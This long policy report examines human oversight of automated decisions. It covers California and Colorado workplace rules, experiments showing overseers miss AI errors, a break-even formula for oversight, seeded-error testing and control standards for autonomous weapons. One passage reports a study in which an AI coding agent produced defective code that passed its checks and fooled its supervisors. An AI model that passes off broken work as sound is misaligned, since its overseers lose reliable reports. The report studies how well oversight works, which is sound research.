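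Unions argue that automated management makes an old problem worse because it is faster, works at a larger scale and is hard for workers to see. Their coalition told the California committee that speed quotas in Amazon warehouses had led workers to skip bathroom breaks. It also cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder sells help with job applications, so its survey is weak evidence of how common this is. The committee gave its own example, in which cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result.

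SB 947 would not fully solve either problem. A reviewer can correctly confirm that a worker missed a quota even if the quota was unsafe, and a lost bonus isn't normally a disciplinary decision. Colorado's law does cover decisions that materially reduce compensation, so it could help the drivers if they were employees.

Civil rights and consumer groups worry more broadly that individual reviews can't easily reveal discrimination, as in the Dutch benefits case. The impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 Act could have exposed such discrimination. The privacy and consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) welcomed the new rulemaking as a way to protect consumers, but rules about notices and reviews can't fully replace the assessments that legislators removed.

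### A warehouse worker dismissed over a score

In a hypothetical warehouse, software scores workers from 0 to 100 based on how many items they scan per hour. It flags anyone who stays below 40 for three weeks. One worker scores 35, 38 and 33 because a conveyor belt near her station keeps breaking down and she has to clear it. A manager sees the flag and decides to dismiss her.

From July 2027, California will require the manager to corroborate the decision because the score is his only reason for it. He opens the scan log and finds the same long gaps that lowered her score. SB 947 seems to allow this as corroboration, although the log doesn't record what she was doing during the gaps. He doesn't have to ask her supervisor, but if he does and learns about the conveyor, he should conclude that the score is misleading, and the employer then can't use it. If he reads only the log, he probably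 fails the privacy agency's second condition. In that case, if the company is large enough for the privacy law to apply, it owed her a notice before it used the system and must explain the system's logic if she asks.

The worker learns from the notice that an automated system was the main basis for her dismissal. If she asks for a description of her data, she may recognise the gaps as the afternoons when the conveyor broke down. SB 947 doesn't entitle her to a second review, so she would have to persuade the employer or complain to the Labor Commissioner. California's older warehouse quota law, which SB 947 leaves in place, may help her more. It requires large warehouses to describe their quotas in writing and, in some circumstances, lets a worker get 90 days of her own speed data.

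In Colorado, nobody has to check the score before the worker loses her job. The employer has 30 days to tell her about the system's role and her rights. Correcting her data probably won't help, because the times in the log are accurate and she has no right to correct the score. A human review could help a great deal, because the reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence and could not just reread the log. That evidence should include the conveyor's repair records and the supervisor's account.

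The trade group AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) reports that the draft rules follow the response times in California's privacy law, which generally allows 45 days. Even if the dismissed employee asks for a review the day she receives the notice, she could wait 75 days after her dismissal for an answer. She would probably have kept her job under a law that combined Colorado's definition of a reviewer with California's requirement to check first.

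The employer could also refuse the review as commercially unreasonable, though this would be hard to defend when a few hours' work could determine whether the employee keeps her job. If it dismisses her in February 2027 and ignores her request for review, she can't sue under the act. The attorney general can't investigate either unless the court has ruled on xAI's request by then.

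## Experiments on whether human overseers catch AI errors

Laws that require human oversight mostly assume that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving recruiters, lenders, doctors and programmers wrong or biased AI output and recording how they responded. In most of these experiments, people missed many of the errors, and in some they also rejected good advice.

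### Lenders and recruiters with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public did as many sums as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" model ignored both characteristics.

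Each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without advice from one of the models. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, they chose Italians less often and, according to the conference paper, began to discriminate against women. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes a weaker effect in its detailed results, where the preference for women shrank overall and reversed mainly among male participants.

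This was not blind obedience. Even when a model rated one applicant far above the other, participants chose the favourite only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than if they had tossed a coin. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. It cost the participants money:

| | Lending: points repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: sums completed |
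|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109 | 59 |
| Professionals with generic AI | 110 | 60 |
| Professionals with fair AI | 107 | 60 |
| Generic AI's own choices | 120 | 65 |
| Fair AI's own choices | 115 | 61 |

On their own, the professionals did no better than random selection. The researchers didn't test the models on a separate group of applicants, so the table may exaggerate how good the models' choices were. The professionals ignored most of the models' useful advice, but their choices still reflected some of the models' bias.

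Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it, and participants rated the generic model just as fair as the fair one. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

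### Choosing between equally good candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed the choices of 528 US adults recruited online to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similarly good CVs, and one was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias.

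Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants favoured white candidates about half the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured them 90 per cent of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, they did so 9 per cent of the time. With more moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's preferences. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor often followed them.

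Lead author Kyra Wilson says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". That seems generous to the participants, who resisted only slightly when every recommended candidate came from the same group.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain much of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. The Washington participants had to choose quickly between equally good candidates, so the advice gave them an easy way to decide, with no downside to following it. The sample was also not limited to recruiters, and nobody had warned the participants about the bias. The researchers discarded about a third of the responses, partly because early participants had received the wrong mix of recommendations.

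The candidates recommended in the Washington experiment were all qualified, so no single recommendation was an error. As with the Dutch benefits model, the fault was visible only in the pattern across many outputs.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The right answer is often easier to establish in medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

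Experience therefore helped, but even the best group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Hospitals probably wouldn't buy a tool that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many mistakes radiologists would make in practice. A more accurate tool would mislead them less often, though they might also trust it more.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment, which compared 223 health professionals' accuracy with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been unaided.

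Language models could make automation bias worse because they present wrong advice fluently and with plausible reasons. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. One group received ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations for six cases, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of them. The average diagnostic score was 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. The course didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, and without an untrained group for comparison, the experiment couldn't show whether it helped at all.

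Doctors can also do badly by ignoring a model that is right. In a 2024 trial with 50 US physicians, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial, found a modest improvement when doctors used the model for patient care tasks.

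Behaviour in clinics may differ from behaviour in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers tried to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in its output.

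### Errors that look like success

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied 36 people who supervised an AI agent as it wrote computer code. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes defective code that passed them. Participants readily found the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks and remained confident that they had checked properly. Some ran only generic tests, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

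In earlier interviews, the researchers had asked 12 regular users of AI when they stopped checking its work. One said they stop once they see that the system "is doing a good job". Another became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. More thorough automatic checks would make some silent errors visible, but the overseer would still be responsible for the rest, which are the hardest to find.

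### What earlier research found

These results mostly agree with older ones. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, which are also what most oversight laws are about. The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but involving a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

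In a paper first published in 2021, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies blame frontline staff for the results. He therefore wanted agencies to prove that oversight works before relying on it.

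Some results are more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could look up the family's records themselves, which is probably why they noticed. The radiologists had only the same image as the supposed AI, and the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw exactly the facts the model had used. Overseers seem to be most useful when they have information that the system lacks.

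### What explanations do to reliance

An explanation helps overseers if it leads them to reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting more right ones. Many explanations don't do this. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When clinicians were also shown which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, including parts unrelated to the disease, their accuracy still fell by 9 points. The difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

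Practice may not help much either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked and had used it for several rounds. An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, probably because people take being given reasons as a sign of competence.

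Explanations help people catch AI errors more when checking them is much easier than doing the task. In a 2023 maze experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. A person can quickly see that a suggested path runs through a wall, even if solving the maze would take a long time. A drug alert that links to the official label is similarly easy to check.

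A feature attribution is harder to use in this way, because it shows the overseer which features affected the recommendation but not whether they should have. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see a grade for each characteristic, which revealed the generic model's preference for men and Germans. They didn't discount those grades, and the grade for nationality even made them more likely to choose Germans. An explanation may therefore need to come with an instruction, such as telling recruiters to disregard any recommendation that depends on nationality.

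### Making the overseer decide first

One remedy for automation bias is to make people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 participants, who were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that most reduced over-reliance. An employer might therefore remove an effective design because staff complain about it.

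The remedy can also make people too stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had already committed to.

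As a different remedy, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs, similar to those used in some workplace bias training. Their choice of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype rose by up to 13 per cent. However, none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the evidence isn't yet strong enough for employers to rely on.

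### When oversight removes more errors than it adds

A remedy that makes overseers more sceptical can lead them to correct more wrong outputs but also to overturn more right ones, so whether it helps depends on the relative size of the two effects. Suppose a system produces 10,000 yes-or-no outputs and 5 per cent are wrong. An overseer who corrects 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and overturns 3 per cent of the right ones removes 200 errors and introduces 285.

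| | Outputs | Changed by the overseer | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Right outputs | 9,500 | 285 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 485 | 585 |

Without her, there would have been 500 errors. She is right about 97 per cent of the correct outputs, but there are so many of them that her mistakes on the other 3 per cent outnumber the errors she corrects.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she overturns. The error rate after oversight is

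e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Oversight helps if this is less than e. Subtracting e from both sides gives (1 − e)f < ec, and therefore

c / f > (1 − e) / e

If the error rate is 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 95/5 = 19. The overseer's ratio is 40/3, or about 13, which is too low. To exceed 19, she would have to correct more than 57 per cent of the errors or overturn fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the right outputs.

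The same overseer would help with a worse system. If 20 per cent of the outputs were wrong, she would need a ratio of only 4, and would reduce the errors from 2,000 to 1,440. She breaks even when the system is wrong about 7 per cent of the time. As systems improve, an overseer who used to help can start adding more errors than she removes, even if she works the same way. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the required ratio is 99, so even someone who caught every error would do net harm if she overturned more than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

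A deployer can avoid part of this problem by sending the overseer only the doubtful cases. If the system can identify 1,000 outputs of which 30 per cent are wrong, an overseer with the same skills corrects 120 of those 300 errors and adds 21 new ones. Total errors fall from 500 to 401, and she has a tenth of the work. This works only if the system can identify its doubtful cases, and it doesn't correct the 200 errors in the outputs she never sees.

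The condition also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a missed tumour is five times as bad as an unnecessary scan, and the overseer's corrections prevent missed tumours while her mistakes only cause unnecessary scans, the required ratio falls from 19 to 3.8 and she does much more good than harm.

The condition means that more than half of the overseer's changes must be right. In the example, only 200 of her 485 changes were. Another overseer who also changed 485 outputs, but corrected 400 errors and added 85, would leave only 185 errors. Both overseers agree with the system about 95 per cent of the time, so a regulator can't tell them apart by their rate of agreement.

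### Checklists and seeded errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company meets Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers could instead observe whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

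A checklist is inexpensive and gives small companies a clear idea of what to do, but it can confirm only that the conditions for oversight exist. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study would have met many of the items on such a list, since they knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, could see how it had graded each characteristic, and were free to ignore it. A questionnaire would be no better, because their answers had little to do with their behaviour. The EU's draft standard on oversight includes testing for automation bias, which could mean either approach.

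The most direct test is to seed known errors and count how many the overseer catches. Airports already do this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) tested 48 people this way as they wrote cover letters with an AI assistant, adding spelling and grammar mistakes to the assistant's suggestions at a fixed rate.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking AI judgement in science. The tester independently establishes the right answer, introduces one known error, and compares a neutral condition with one that explicitly calls for an audit. A regulator could adapt this comparison to test human overseers. If overseers find the error only when told to look for it, they have the necessary knowledge but don't use it in their normal routine. If they miss it in both conditions, they need different training or better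 information.

A reliable test takes a lot of work. Suppose a lender seeds 50 errors and a loan officer catches 20. Her true correction rate could easily be from 26 to 55 per cent. The lender also has to include correct outputs to estimate how often she wrongly overturns them. If she overturns 30 out of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 2 and 4 per cent, so she could still be above or below the 2.1 per cent limit in the earlier example. Reviewing those 1,000 files at four minutes each would take her about 67 hours. A large bank could divide the work among many officers, but a small lender would struggle.

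Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it far more often when targets are rare. A test in which a third of the outputs are wrong would therefore probably overstate the share of errors that overseers catch in practice. The tester also has to remove seeded errors before they affect anyone, since a fake refusal could deny a real applicant a loan.

Tests with seeded errors measure only whether overseers catch the mistakes that the tester thought of. They also don't reveal discrimination spread over many plausible decisions. To detect that, a tester would need something closer to the Washington experiment, comparing how often overseers choose equally qualified candidates from each group. Langer and colleagues add that results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test when the system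 or the staff change. Most experiments so far have used artificial tasks and indirect measures, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), so a company can't cite published research instead of testing its own overseers.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight doesn't work. It would be safer to choose which systems to test based on how much harm an uncaught error could do.

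A cheaper test is to have an expert judge whether more than half of a sample of the overseer's changes were right. This works only where someone can establish the truth afterwards. A lender, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The test also doesn't count the errors an overseer misses, so an overseer who makes two good corrections a year would pass, although she might be missing almost all of the AI's errors.

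### Reasons for oversight that error rates leave out

Some defenders of oversight would object that it was never only about catching errors. A count of 500 or 585 errors doesn't measure the other purposes oversight may serve. Wilson and colleagues' reasons for keeping a human involved include accountability and reasoning that people can challenge. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that the Court of Justice of the EU has linked human intervention with fairness in the SCHUFA case and in one about airline passenger data. Many people would also find it undignified to lose a job or a benefit without anyone considering their situation, even if the decision was correct.

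These are good reasons for some kinds of oversight, but weaker reasons for others. An applicant gains no dignity from an employee who spends twenty seconds confirming her rejection without learning anything about her. She needs someone who will listen to her and can change the outcome, and that person doesn't have to approve the other 9,999 decisions.

Accountability requires someone with real control over the system to answer for its results. A reviewer with 400 files a day and no say in which model her employer buys doesn't have that control. Blaming her for what she missed would be unfair and would help the managers who chose the system avoid blame. It is often better to hold the manager who sets the number of files accountable.

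Appeals serve both accuracy and fairness. The person appealing can supply facts that the system lacked, and people with a wrong decision are more likely to appeal, so the reviewer sees a much higher share of errors than exists among all decisions. Among the Dutch childcare files that the benefits agency sampled, 65 of 102 objections or requests for revision succeeded. If each success corrected a real error, review would reduce errors as long as the reviewer's rate of correcting wrong decisions was more than about 0.6 (37/65) times her rate of overturning right ones. Even a reviewer who changed decisions at random would meet that condition, though she would reduce errors only among people who appealed.

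## Human judgement and control over weapons

Unlike a wrongly refused application, a missile strike can't be reversed on appeal, so human oversight of weapons has to work before or during the attack. The EU's AI Act excludes systems for exclusively military use. The two most important texts are a directive of the US Department of Defense and a draft by a United Nations expert group. Both make context part of the standard. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, and the draft calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control.

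### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once somebody activates it. If an operator watches it and can stop it, the directive calls it "operator-supervised" but still classifies it as autonomous.

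A specific group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not any tank of a given model. The classification can also depend on how soldiers use the weapon. A missile that searches for its target only after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in view when the missile starts searching. If the crew fired the same missile towards a road full of similar vehicles, it would in effect select its own target.

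The design duties apply to both classes. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off by clear procedures. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. "Relevant personnel" must be able to explain and audit its technology and data sources, but this could mean the engineers rather than the operator. The directive doesn't require an inherently interpretable model. Operators and commanders need to know what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions, which is closer to knowing what a risk score means than to following its calculation.

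Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changes. The goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify.

An autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. These officials all belong to the department, but it must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must also report to Congress each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved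 and deployed.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or involve many missiles at once, as long as the weapons select only equipment as targets. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, whether or not the attack is fast or large.

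### Why nobody has to approve each target

Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding to send an autonomous weapon against a certain type of target in a certain area at a certain time. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement over the use of force requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. It quotes a 2018 US government paper, which calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and adds that the right level of judgement can differ even between functions of a single weapon.

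The United States has a practical reason for not requiring an operator to approve each target, since an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. It also argues that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. That may be true of some weapons, but the argument depends on test results that outsiders mostly can't see. Approving each target would not reliably prevent mistakes either, because people often accept a machine's wrong output. But when a commander makes the judgement in advance, the situation may have changed by the time the weapon fires.

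In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The annual review is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy. The department must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of a new version before the public does.

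The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up AI adoption. It calls for systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action as needed, but it doesn't repeat the phrase about human judgement. A new directive could therefore weaken that phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law in its draft defence bill. Doing so would make the phrase harder to drop.

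The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 and added a chapter on the future, according to a Bloomberg review carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The chapter describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the chapter describes the future and the official described current practice.

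### The UN draft text

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts negotiated a "rolling text", which the Dutch chair revised as the talks went on. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a draft covering weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It allows their use only in accordance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to reduce civilian harm, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The draft also calls for context-appropriate human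 judgement and control.

The group's 2023 report advised states to achieve such control by limiting, when necessary, the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The rolling text included these limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) considered the measures in the August 2026 draft practical operational guidance. That draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC connected these requirements with the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, since a commander who can't anticipate a weapon's effects can't limit them.

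Negotiators disagreed about when the human has to exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether control could sometimes be more indirect, for example if a person exercised it before the system selected a target. If so, programming a weapon to stay within a certain area may be enough; otherwise, somebody has to be able to assess the target the weapon has found.

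### Stronger and weaker formulas

A November 2024 draft would have prohibited using systems that operate without context-appropriate control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This prohibition had probably been removed by January 2026, because one delegation called for it again. Reaching Critical Will reports that other participants complained that agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. That wording was back by August.

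The United States and Russia then had much of the text removed on the last day of talks in September, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026). The deletions included requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", and that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a fuller Ukrainian summary, adds that the session lasted about 15 hours and that each of the two delegations brought around ten lawyers, twice as many as others. The Post relied on three people who knew about the closed meetings, so the exact wording each state opposed is uncertain.

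Deleting the duty to verify fits US policy, because that duty would rule out any weapon that finds its target after the operator has lost contact with it. Russia and the United States also maintain that existing law is sufficient. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye accepted the report but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the report's references to judgement and control set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control.

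States that wanted more than existing law argued that it places duties on people but leaves unclear who is responsible when a machine selects the wrong target. In September 2025, 42 of these states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that the number had risen to over 70 by August 2026.

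### The Review Conference of November 2026

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva to open formal negotiations on binding rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

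The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

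The compromise goes further than the earlier mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But it creates no duty for anyone using a weapon today, and any state can still block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but the main producers of autonomous weapons might not join the resulting treaty.

### Tracking and tracing

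The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a definition of control that doesn't depend on when the human acts. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control what they do if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines acting together, and set two conditions:

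- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If a fact gives those people a reason not to attack, the system should not attack.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

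Having a person approve every target may not ensure either responsiveness or responsibility. Her approval doesn't make the system more responsive to civilians standing next to a tank if all she sees is a label saying "tank", and she can't properly take responsibility for the attack if nobody has told her how often the label is wrong.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, so it will arrive in 50 seconds. If four missiles arrive together, an officer has about 12 seconds to consider each. An automatic defence that operates without her approval can still meet the tracking condition fairly well, because the relevant reasons are to stop missiles and spare everything else, and on the open sea, speed and course usually distinguish missiles from other objects. It can also meet the tracing condition if the captain knows the system's limits, decides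 when to switch it to automatic, and has officers who can stop it.

A ship's automatic defence system may hit the wrong target near an airport or among friendly aircraft. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as a missile and shot it down, killing its two crew members. The battery's operators could have held fire but had very little time. A captain may therefore need to leave automatic mode off in crowded airspace and accept a greater risk to the ship.

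A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. Suppose a commander sends one to search 100 square kilometres for tanks for two hours. The munition may recognise tanks very reliably, but if it recognises only tanks, it can't respond to the commander's reasons not to attack one whose crew is surrendering or one parked beside a full shelter. Tracing the result to a responsible person is also harder, because the manufacturer may know what the munition mistakes for a tank while the commander knows what is in the area. Unless training brings this knowledge together, nobody understands enough to answer for the result.

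Limits on area and time help here. Suppose vehicles that the munition could mistake for a tank enter at random, on average one per 100 square kilometres per hour. The expected number is

rate × area × time = 0.01 × 100 × 2 = 2

and the probability that at least one enters is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 per cent. With a limit of 4 square kilometres and 15 minutes, the expected number is 0.01 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.01, and the probability falls to about 1 per cent. Limiting the type of target lowers the rate, since fewer vehicles look like a large radar station than like a truck. Scale matters because fifty munitions, each with its own small area, would bring the probability of at least one such vehicle back up to 39 per cent.

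These limits make the munition less likely to encounter a situation it can't handle, but they don't enable it to recognise surrender. An operator could do so only by seeing the target shortly before the strike, which requires a working link.

The directive also treats the two weapons differently. It exempts the supervised ship defence from senior review but requires review for the munition, because "tanks in this area" is a general class of targets. The munition doesn't need review if the operator picks out a particular formation first. The tracking condition justifies this difference but sets no threshold for how responsive a weapon has to be, so two governments could accept the condition and still disagree about the munition.

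### Whether the phrase permits almost anything

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised US directive for leaving ambiguities in the 2012 version unresolved, including what "appropriate" means. The same objection applies to the UN phrase. A commander who sends fifty munitions over a whole district for a day can call that appropriate to the context, because the text sets no numerical limits. His own government would usually decide whether he was right. Türkiye's reading weakens the phrase further, because it means the standard adds nothing to existing law and so gives critics no new argument.

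Defenders of flexible wording reply that a rule requiring human approval of every target would ban ship defences that navies already rely on. An officer with 12 seconds per missile could comply only by approving every target, so the rule would protect nobody.

A fixed rule can have exceptions, so this is a good argument only against a rule that has none. The US directive's exemption for local defence sets out the features that matter: an operator supervises the weapon, it targets equipment, and the attack leaves little time. The ICRC recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. A ship's defence against missiles could be allowed under those rules without anyone having to decide what "appropriate" means.

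A list of exceptions can go out of date, and governments can widen it, as the US did with its exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. They may also call an offensive weapon defensive. But critics can at least check a weapon against the wording of an exception and identify the condition it fails.

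## Proposals for general-purpose models and AI agents

Limits on a munition's area, time and type of target work because its users know what it is for. Nobody knows in advance what people will use a large language model for. Such a model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, and it can write computer code for one customer and summarise job applications for another. Companies also use these models to build agents, which pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on their own, such as searching files, sending messages or making payments.

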